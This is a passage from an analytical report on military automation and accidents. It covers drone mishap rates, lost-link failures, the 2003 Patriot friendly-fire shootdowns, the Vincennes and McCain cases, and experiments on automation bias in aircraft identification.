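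Tvaryanas and colleagues found human factors in 133 of the mishaps, or 60.2 percent. Failures above the level of the individual act contributed to more than half of all the mishaps. Errors of skill were more common in the Air Force, and violations in the Army. In the Air Force, unsafe acts tended to occur alongside problems in the technological environment, which includes the controls and displays. In the Army and Navy, they tended to occur alongside problems in organizational processes. The study ended before the Army had the Gray Eagle, so it cannot explain that aircraft's record, but it suggests that neither training nor design fully explains mishaps, even within one service.

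Later work also found problems with the Air Force's controls and displays. *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008) reviewed 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from fiscal 1997 to 2005 and traced most of them to organizational factors and the technological environment. An earlier Federal Aviation Administration report, *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, concluded that many drone accidents could have been anticipated by analyzing the user interfaces and procedures. That conclusion supports Ding's argument about confusing controls. It also fits high reliability theory, since a good organization could have done that analysis at any time.

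The share of mishaps attributed to human causes varies widely between studies, so a figure like 60.2 percent is less certain than it looks. A 2003 Defense Department study put the share at 17 percent, and other studies put it between 34 and 51 percent. In the Federal Aviation Administration's report, it ranged from 21 to 68 percent depending on the aircraft. Some of this variation is real, since a drone with an unreliable engine will have a smaller share of mishaps caused by human error. The rest probably comes from differences in what each team counted as a mishap and as a human cause. HFACS is also applied only to flights that went wrong, so it cannot show whether poor supervision is less common on safe flights.

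Robert Nullmeyer, a psychologist who worked with the Air Force's research laboratory, found that equipment was the main cause of Predator mishaps from 1997 to 2006 but that human error caused 83 percent of the more recent ones. The share caused by human error can rise even if crews are not getting worse, because engines may have become more reliable. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the mishap rate was also rising, which makes better engines a less likely explanation.

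The Shadow, a small Army surveillance drone, is the clearest case of crews making more errors. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021) reported that its annual flight hours fell from 77,286 in fiscal 2017 to about 30,700 in fiscal 2021, while its rate of moderately serious mishaps (Classes B and C) nearly doubled. Human error caused 40 percent of its mishaps in fiscal 2019–2021, up from 17 percent in the three years before. If the overall rate doubled between those two periods, the rate of mishaps from human error rose almost fivefold and the rate of all others rose by less than half.

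Loss of practice is the obvious explanation and would fit high reliability theory well, but units that fly less may also make shorter flights, with more launches and landings per hour. Koch, who worked in the Army's safety center, blames poor supervision and skipped checklists, and wants commanders to make spot checks, which would help under either explanation.

### When the link is lost

A remotely piloted aircraft depends on a radio or satellite link to its operator. If the link fails, the aircraft is supposed to follow instructions the crew loaded beforehand, such as flying to a safe point and circling until the link returns. Because the aircraft flies without its operator during that time, lost links are the closest thing in the crash records to loss of control.

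Seven of the 35 Gray Eagle mishaps that C4ISRNET reviewed involved lost links. Another four involved uncommanded movements, and two aircraft ran out of fuel while circling. These figures cover only failures that ended in a Class A mishap. Calculating how often the backup instructions fail would require a count of all lost links, including those in which the drone circled and waited as planned.

A crew's mistake before takeoff can turn a lost link into a crash. Koch describes an Army crew that did not load the lost-link settings required by the checklist and did not point an antenna at the ground station. The drone flew until it ran out of fuel and came down in the water. Once the link was lost, the crew could not correct the settings. A second person checking them before launch could probably have prevented the accident.

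Software can also fail to carry out correct instructions. In August 2010 the Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from turning back by itself as programmed, and it entered the restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control. This comes closer to loss of control than the Army crash does, because the aircraft departed from its programmed plan. Better training could not have corrected the software, though more testing might have exposed the fault sooner. Because this was a test flight, the Navy found the fault before relying on the aircraft in combat, but a failure so close to Washington was still dangerous.

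Neither aircraft was choosing targets. A loitering munition that searches for targets beyond radio range would be in a lost-link state by design, so the limits its crew set on where it may fly and when it must end its search would have to work every time.

### The Apache and the Shadow

Organizations can also fail to learn that a system is unsuited to its job, even when the system does not crash. The Army tried to pair Shadow drones with Apache attack helicopters from about 2014 to 2025. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer whose squadron took part, explains this effort in terms of culture.

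Early results from pairing Apache helicopters with drones were promising. An Army task force tried it in Iraq in 2006, and the brigade's commander recalled that missions succeeded up to 95 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent when the aircraft worked alone. The task force experimented constantly and kept changing its hardware and software.

Eight years later the Army was retiring its scout helicopters and needed a replacement. It chose the Shadow, which was already familiar and could be controlled by an Apache pilot after a handover. The drones were to provide extra surveillance for the helicopters and mark targets for them. But the Shadow was becoming obsolete, and it soon became clear that the pairing did not make units more effective in combat. Some units began to deploy without their Shadows. One company commander explained that better surveillance aircraft were already available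 where the unit was going.

The Army nevertheless kept the program for about a decade and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Steckler says officers won promotion by going along and reporting success, while junior leaders had no good way to report problems. Steckler's squadron was the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly because of its commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the concept in 2024, months after announcing it would end the program.

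This is one insider's account, and Steckler argues for a much bigger role for drones. But the units' decision to leave the aircraft behind is hard to reconcile with the Army's claims of success. Public statements about safety were also too optimistic. In 2018 Tate said all of the Army's drone accident rates were improving, but Koch found that the rates for the Shadow and the Gray Eagle rose over the next three fiscal years.

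The pairing is evidence of weak feedback, but Steckler does not link it to any crash. Operators in units that stopped using their Shadows may have had less practice, which could have contributed to the rise in human error that Koch found, but neither Steckler nor Koch makes that connection. More generally, an army that rewards reports of success may also hear too little about near misses, which are often the least damaging warning of an accident.

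### What the latest rates leave out

Accident figures for American military aircraft in general have improved recently, but they include little information about drones. The American military had 54 Class A aviation mishaps in 2024, the most since 2018, and 39 in 2025. By late May 2026 the Air Force had recorded 11 for the year, its lowest rate of the decade so far. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which compiled these totals, did not give a separate rate for drones. By August 2025 the Air Force had reported three drone mishaps that year, compared with seven in 2024.

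Mishap rates do not include all aircraft lost in war. The same magazine counted 14 Air Force aircraft destroyed by late May 2026, more than the number of Class A mishaps, and attributed the losses to the war with Iran. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet* reports that at least 35 Reapers were lost in combat and accidents over the last few years. The rates also exclude mistaken attacks. A strike on the wrong people, like the one in Kabul in 2021, does not count as a mishap if the drone lands safely. A low crash rate shows that a service can keep its aircraft in the air, which is only a small part of using a weapon safely.

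The biggest gap concerns cheap drones. Only one of the Shadow's 271 mishaps in C4ISRNET's review was Class A, a mid-air collision with a transport plane over Afghanistan in 2011. Destroying a Shadow did not by itself cost enough to qualify. Judged by Class A mishaps alone, the Shadow would have looked like the Army's safest aircraft in fiscal 2024, when it had none. But it had 13 less serious flight mishaps in 10,541 hours that year, or 123 per 100,000 hours, while the Army's crewed aircraft had about eight per 100,000 even with Class A included.

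These figures are even less likely to include accidents involving small expendable drones. Most of those used in Ukraine cost less than $1,000 each, according to Steckler, so a single accident would have to destroy at least 2,500 of them to reach the Class A threshold on cost alone. Ukraine sends out roughly 9,000 drones a day, often flown by pilots trained in wartime. Many of the drones are meant to be destroyed on their first flight, so flight hours are a poor measure of exposure. Failures per launch would be more useful, along with records of where each failed drone came down and whether it hurt anyone, but few militaries publish such data.

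## Accident investigations of automated air defences and warships

Mishap rates exclude mistaken attacks, but militaries investigate the worst of them, and several have involved air defences that can fire by themselves. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Investigators could examine what the computer showed each crew, how the crew responded and how their service had trained them. People decided to fire at the airliner and apparently at the Tornado, but the Patriot that hit the F/A-18 fired automatically, although the officer in charge had meant only to get it ready.

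### Similar machines in two services

Patriot and Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors to them. Before either system fires, a person or the computer must classify the radar track as friendly, unknown or hostile. The evidence includes the track's position, speed and electronic emissions, and the response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that prompts an aircraft to send a coded reply.

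Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare how much of this work each system can take over.

| What the computer does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the track, which the crew identifies | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels the track as friendly, unknown or hostile | Identification doctrine, plus separate rules that send IFF queries within a chosen area and remove false tracks | Automatic identification mode |
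| Picks out the threats, at which the crew then fires | Auto SM doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode |
| Fires at threats unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

"Doctrine" here means rules programmed into Aegis, and "SM" is the Standard Missile it fires. With the settings in the last row, both systems are autonomous weapons supervised by a person.

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and the Navy used automated air defences in nearly opposite ways. In 2002 the Army told Patriot crews to fight in automatic engagement mode by default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Its crews trained by repeating fixed drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they could do this manually even while Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the identification friend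 or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty.

This is useful evidence that a service can choose how far to rely on a machine, but the two systems differ somewhat. Hawley (2017), drawing on 35 years of work with Patriot, describes its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. An Aegis crew can switch on some identification rules and leave others off. The Army's crews may therefore have relied more on the computer partly because Patriot's design gave them less to do.

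The 1991 manual is also weaker evidence of a sceptical Navy than it first appears. The Navy issued it three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it may reflect lessons from that case. Under the manual, sailors also had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct IFF reply came. An Army crew reasoned in much the same way when it fired at the Tornado.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, a Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent toward an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

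The British board of inquiry found many contributing failures, which the Ministry of Defence summarized in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The table pairs the main ones with the kind of work that might have corrected them.

| Failure | Work that might have corrected it |
|---|---|
| The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have | Adjusting the software to the enemy |
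| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Planning the deployment |
| The battery had no codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used | Distributing codes before operations began |
| The Tornado's own IFF had a fault that the cockpit did not display | Better warnings, and a check after takeoff |
| The published route to the air base did not allow for the Patriots' positions | Coordinating flights with air defences |
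| The crew had practiced on generic threats and not on false alarms | Training |

Only the last row concerns the crew's own preparation. The missing communications equipment probably mattered a lot, because the crew could reach its battalion only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery and had a poor picture of what else was in the sky. (The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was cut off from other units, not that it fired by itself.) The effect of the missing codes is harder to judge, because the board thought they made the accident more likely but also suspected a power failure in the Tornado's IFF, which could have stopped the unencrypted signal too.

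The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Whether the crew could have waited depends on how much time it had, which the Ministry of Defence puts at about one minute and Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals. A crew trained to doubt the computer might have held its fire if it had a minute, but even an excellent crew would have had little chance to check anything in ten seconds.

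It is also unclear which engagement mode the battery was in. According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, which would fit semiautomatic mode. Kahn and colleagues write that a person confirmed the target in some of the 2003 incidents, but they don't specify which ones. If a person did confirm this target, the approval added almost nothing, because that person had no information that the computer lacked.

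*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures. Practical drift therefore explains little here, and an inspection of the crew's compliance with its manual would have found no violations.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could then stay in automatic mode but could not launch missiles. According to Hawley, this precaution contributed to the next shootdown, about ten days later.

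Interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The interceptor used its own radar seeker for the last part of its flight. There was no missile to detect, and the seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

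Hawley says the officer either did not know what mode the batteries were in or forgot it in the rush. The commanders had in effect turned a routine readiness command into an order to fire, apparently without making sure that everyone who might give it understood this. Practice with the new standby arrangement, or a display warning that "ready" now meant "fire", could have prevented the mistake. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand because the officer could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair and that the board was judging with hindsight.

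A third incident, between the two shootdowns, shows that Patriot crews were also at risk from friendly aircraft. A Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

### Why so many of the engagements were mistakes

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriots were defending. American Patriots engaged all nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of their engagements were mistakes.

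The Patriots shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 friendly sorties. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, about 0.2 percent of engagements would have been wrong. An automatic setting that is reasonable during a mass missile attack can therefore be a bad choice when almost everything in the sky is friendly. The choice of setting is a matter of doctrine, and the Defense Science Board judged that the Army's largely automatic use of Patriot was a poor match for the conditions.

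The board also blamed Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, which had performed badly in many training exercises before the war. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft could not reliably share and match their tracks, although people tended to assume that they did. It noted that data were often too scarce to establish the exact causes of the shootdowns. Its full report and the Army's board reports are classified, so outsiders must rely on summaries and on people like Hawley who have read the originals.

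### How the Army came to trust the automatic mode

According to Hawley, the Patriot's engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A false shot would have mattered little in a nuclear war, and there were far fewer objects at that altitude for the computer to misidentify. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

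When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Scuds. The Army was very pleased with the Patriot after the war, despite the failure at Dhahran and outsiders' doubts about how many Scuds it had hit. Hawley says there were also anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks of automating air defence, but the Army kept using automatic mode and then reduced its crews' experience and training.

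After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team found that the problem went well beyond the crews. Designers had automated the Patriot without working out what was left for people to do or whether they could do it. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the software fixes were incomplete and the test findings did not reach training or tactics. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

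Patriot crews were taught to fight an air battle much as they were taught to set up the equipment, as a routine to master. The Army's board of inquiry wrote that the Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to a July 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

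Hawley has a stake in this explanation, since human performance is his specialty and the shootdowns vindicated his advice. But he gave that advice 11 years before the accidents, which makes it better evidence than an explanation offered afterward. He recalls a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team telling him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

### What the Army changed

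The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, reacted first. After the F/A-18 shootdown, it barred the units from firing, even in self-defense, without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval, so the order largely removed the Patriot from the war. The restriction did no harm because no more missiles came, but it might have led to deaths on the ground against a better-armed enemy.

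The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and rewrote the software. It also began teaching crews that the computer could be wrong and how to question its classifications. For one test, it added a fire coordination center at battalion headquarters, similar to the room from which a Navy crew fights an Aegis ship. Under the old arrangement, two people in a van ran an engagement.

In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) count a decision to fire as under human control only if it comes from conscious problem solving. Simply accepting the computer's recommendation does not qualify. They wanted crews to master routine operations and then learn to handle unreliable automation and confusing situations, but warned that short training and the Army's habit of moving people between jobs made this difficult.

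Soldiers began training in late 2005 to test the new software, and the test confirmed part of that warning. Hawley's team saw the unit complete its scheduled training without reaching the required level of performance. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the Army's training standard did not prepare operators well enough to use the software. According to Hawley, officials who requested the software's conditional release mostly ignored these problems.

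This test provides some of the best evidence on the Patriot, because earlier errors recurred after the design had changed but much of the training had not. However, the test included no well-trained unit for comparison, so it cannot show how many errors better training would have prevented. Some of the old design's faults may also have remained in the new software.

By 2017 the Army had still not substantially lengthened training, and operators did not stay in the job long enough to become truly proficient. Hawley reported that similar incidents continued to occur in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. He had also become less confident that training could solve the problem. People are poor at watching a machine for hours and then intervening at the right moment, and he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for such a job. If he is right, there is a limit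 to what organizational capacity can achieve with this kind of weapon, even in a very good military.

### The Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. Official investigators found that the ship's Aegis system had worked correctly and shown the plane climbing. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis also identified it as civilian. The crew had nevertheless reported a military aircraft descending toward the ship.

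This case is strong evidence that putting several trained people between the computer and the missile is not enough to make a military safe. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a computer that was wrong, while the Vincennes crew fired even though their computer was right. Extra people help only if they see different information or are willing to disagree. Several people on the Vincennes made the same wrong report about the airliner's altitude. Similarly, reviewers before the Belgrade embassy bombing passed the same wrong location from one check to the next.

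The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Their ship was already in combat, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. Investigators for Congress and the Navy emphasized "scenario fulfillment", in which a team overlooks evidence that does not fit what it expects. On this explanation, pressure and stress were the main cause, and training was too weak to overcome them.

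Ding gives a different explanation in *Machine Failing*. The Aegis display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. To work this out during a battle, controllers had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had used similar earlier systems in the Vietnam War. He had pushed for the display to show the rate of change, and remembers "literally screaming" at his boss about it.

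Aegis may also have misled the crew. It appears to have changed the airliner's track number automatically after another ship entered a different number for the same plane. When someone on the Vincennes asked about the old number, it already belonged to an American aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. If so, the crew was reading correct data about the wrong plane, rather than rejecting good advice from the machine. Ding treats this account as possible but not certain. In another account, someone mistook the airliner's falling distance for a falling altitude. Stress could have contributed under any of these explanations, because it makes a confusing display harder to read.

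An Aegis set to fire automatically might not have shot down the airliner, but that would have depended on the rules the crew had programmed. In 2003, the Patriot's rules were so broad that the system misidentified a descending Tornado jet as a missile.

### Bad procurement or bad organization?

Ding uses the Vincennes and the Patriot to support his theory that accidents with military software begin in procurement. The Navy contributed to the design of the Aegis display only by reviewing a written specification and then, as Jaffe recalls, returning for one meeting of a few hours. In sea trials, crews could work out roughly when and from where a test target would come. A congressional audit listed many such limits on testing. The auditors did their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight cannot explain their criticism.

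Ding extends the argument to a collision that did not involve weapons. On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The captain had switched the ship's new navigation system into a backup mode, which let several stations take over the steering. The crew then lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The controls were touch screens, so sailors could not feel the position of the throttles as they could with physical ones. Ding reports that the National Transportation Safety Board concluded this design made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors experts when it modernized the system. When it surveyed crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

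The McCain also had serious problems that were not the designers' fault. The sailors on the bridge were acutely tired, the ship was understaffed, and the crew had too little training on the system. The captain routinely used the backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of the automatic functions. This is a better example of practical drift than the Patriot cases, because a local workaround that began as a reasonable response to a confusing machine and poor manuals had become normal and removed built-in safeguards. The collision also suggests that the care Kahn and colleagues saw in the Navy's handling of Aegis did not extend to everything aboard its ships.

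Ding's example of good software development is the planning tool that the US Air Force used in the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software team, had developed it in short cycles with constant feedback from users. The evacuation's 2,627 flights in 17 days overloaded the tool, and it began to fail. Within 12 hours the team had made several fixes, consulting staff in the operations center throughout. The program that Kessel Run replaced began with a 2006 contract to Lockheed Martin and still had little contact with users a decade later.

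The Kabul airlift is good evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs, but weaker evidence about accidents. The worst likely result of a planning failure was an aircraft taking off without a tanker to refuel it and having to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. A planner can often catch such an error before takeoff, but nobody could undo the Patriot's strike on the Tornado. The planning software also failed under a load that its makers had not foreseen. Building it with users shortened the failure but did not prevent it.

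The details of both shootdowns suggest that more experienced operators could have made the Patriot much safer, contrary to Ding's strongest claim, which is that they had too little time and information to do so. The British board thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and it faulted the crew's training on false alarms. The officer in the F/A-18 case needed only to know what one order would do. Ding is more convincing about why crews were in such a weak position to begin with. Testers had found the classification problem years earlier, but the Army neither fully corrected it nor warned its operators.

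That last failure involved both procurement and training, so it makes little sense to treat bad procurement as an alternative to organizational capacity as an explanation. A military that cannot write good requirements, involve users in design or act on test results lacks an important part of that capacity. Contractors have their own interests, and Ding argues that they resist better methods, but the Army and Navy chose what to accept. Kessel Run supports this view, because the Air Force improved its software by building a new organization inside the service.

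The distinction still matters for predicting accidents, because capacity can differ widely between the office that buys a weapon and the unit that fires it. A country that imports a finished system has little influence over its design, so even crews trained to the highest standard may be misled by the display. If Ding is right, a forecast of that country's accidents should depend heavily on how the exporting country developed the software, whereas if Hawley is right, it should depend at least as much on how long the importing country's operators stay in their jobs. The American cases can't be used to tell which is right, because the design and the crew's preparation were both poor in each of them.

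### Crews without accidents

Investigators studied these crews because they had been involved in accidents. Up to 40 American Patriot fire units and 22 from four other countries took part in the 2003 war, and almost none fired at a friendly aircraft. Many of their crews presumably had the same training as the crew that hit the Tornado. Poor training may have raised the risk for all of them, but it cannot by itself explain why that crew had the accident and others did not.

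Two shootdowns are also too few to compare good and bad units. If half of the 40 American units had been excellent, both shootdowns would still have come from the other half by chance about a quarter of the time, even if training made no difference. Comparing the Army with the Navy is also difficult because each service has had only a few known disasters with these systems, and ships at sea face different traffic from batteries near a busy air base.

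Records of near misses would help much more. According to Ding, pilots in 2003 feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. Each time the computer mislabelled a friendly aircraft, the crew either caught the error or came closer to firing. A log of these events that included each crew's training and experience would show how often crews corrected the machine and which crews did it best. The 22 allied units would be a natural comparison group, since they used the same family of weapon in the same war under different training systems.

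What investigators look for also affects what they find. The official report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. Ding says serving officers on investigation boards tend to avoid blaming senior procurement officials. Hawley looks for problems with human performance and Ding for problems with software development, and each finds them in the Patriot. An accident with this many contributing failures can support several theories, so the number of times each cause appears in such reports is weak evidence of which one matters most.

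### Friendly fire since 2024

In November 2024, Kahn and colleagues wrote that the Navy had suffered at least one lethal failure with Aegis. A month later, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea while trying to intercept Houthi missiles (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The loss is another reason to doubt that the Navy's approach prevents mistaken attacks. These facts do not establish whether the crew was using an automatic mode, or whether the first error came from a person, the software or a failed exchange of data, so it would be premature to group the Gettysburg incident with either the Patriot cases or the Vincennes.

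A larger loss followed on March 2, 2026, local time, when three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Within days, the magazine New Lines published an article connecting the shootdown to the dangers of AI systems, although neither government had explained it.

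Press reports then pointed to a different cause. Air Data News reported that, according to people familiar with the early findings, a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the American jets. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that the Kuwaiti jet was responding to Iranian drones at the time, and that Central Command had not publicly confirmed the account. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service had listed all three losses as friendly fire, but that public information still did not fully explain why the aircraft were misidentified.

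If a fighter pilot fired, the case has little to do with automated air defence. It might still involve organizational capacity, since American and Kuwaiti forces had to share crowded airspace and tell each other's aircraft from Iranian ones. The same caution applies to an American F-16 whose pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. Slayton reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment attributes the incident to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It was not yet clear whether anything had hit the F-16 directly.

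## Experiments on training and trust in automated advice

Nobody can rerun the Patriot shootdowns with a better-trained crew, but an experiment can approximate that comparison. If two groups see the same pictures and get the same computer advice, and differ only in their training, any gap in their answers comes from the training or from chance. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that militaries are unusually well placed to benefit from such training because they have so much control over how their people prepare and what rules they follow. Kahn, who also co-wrote the comparison of Patriot and Aegis, offers this as an argument rather than a finding.

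People can misuse automated advice in two opposite ways. Automation bias means following the advice when their own evidence shows it is wrong, as the Army had in effect taught its Patriot crews to do. Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice that is right. Training that only made soldiers more suspicious of computers would reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion, so an experiment has to count both kinds of error.

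### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell their own military's aircraft from an adversary's. Participants learned a few identifying features, such as the shape of the tail, and did five practice rounds with no time limit, finding out each time whether they were right. They then did ten test rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of either ten or seven seconds. After each answer, a supposed teammate recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and participants could keep their answer or change it.

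The advice varied in three ways, which made eight conditions. It came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, the adviser had received "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and the advice was right or wrong. In a ninth condition, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions, familiarity with AI and experience using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after advice from the AI. The chance was 25 percent for people with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

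If the same curve applied to one person over time, a short introduction to AI could make an operator more likely to defer to the machine, and only much longer training would reverse this. An outsider who counted training hours might then rate a military as better prepared even though its operators had become worse. But the curve compares different people, whose knowledge of AI was not randomly assigned. Its right-hand end also depends on very few of them, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

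Switching also doesn't necessarily indicate over-reliance. The advice was wrong about as often as it was right, so a person who rarely switched may have resisted bad advice or ignored good advice. A separate, more informative analysis of accuracy found that among people who had done badly during practice, the share of AI advice used accurately rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

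### Cadets and the public

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

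The researchers saw reasons for the cadets to do worse or better than the public. Future officers might defer to machines because they expect battle to be too fast for careful thought. But West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and AI, and cadets have a strong incentive to learn to use tools their lives may depend on.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
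| Switched after advice, from the summary statistics | 14% | 23% |
| Switched after advice, from the comparison of conditions | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| – adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| – adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| – AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| – human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Automation bias, easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Algorithm aversion, easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

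The study gives two overall switching rates for each group, and it is unclear why one is about half the other. The cadets switched much less by either measure. Only the lower rates are broken down by type of adviser, so only they can be used to compare advisers.

Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but whether it was a human or a machine made little difference. The public barely responded to either difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behavior as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and listening more to a well-tested system would be sensible in real life. In the experiment, however, the cadets had only been told about the testing, and the advisers described as well tested were wrong about as often as the others.

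Soldiers have to do the same, so their trust can only be as well founded as the testing and what they hear about it. Patriot crews' training left out the classification errors that testers had found, so crews who responded to official assurances as the cadets did would have trusted the Patriot too much.

### What the error rates count

The study measures automation bias and algorithm aversion using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. It counts an instance of automation bias when someone switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. This happened 20 times among the cadets and 143 times among the public.

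The percentages in the table understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The study reports 1,592 rounds for the public, close to the 1,560 or so expected if all of these were counted (702 people, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions). A further analysis, which covers only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, better measures how easily each group was misled. It estimates automation bias at 8.3 percent for the cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

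The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. The AI's advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so a rate of 45 percent of all rounds means that people failed to switch in roughly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. Many of them had probably already given the correct answer and so agreed with the AI, which is not aversion. The cadets probably gave more correct answers at the start, so their rate of real aversion could be lower than the other group's, even though the totals are nearly equal. The same flaw affects the study's conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

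A better measure would count only the rounds in which the advice contradicted a person's first answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) used this method in a different experiment. When participants were wrong and the AI was right, those with experience of AI switched 47.1 percent of the time and those without it 51.0 percent. This small difference does not support the idea that experience with AI reduces aversion to its advice.

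### Training, skill or selection

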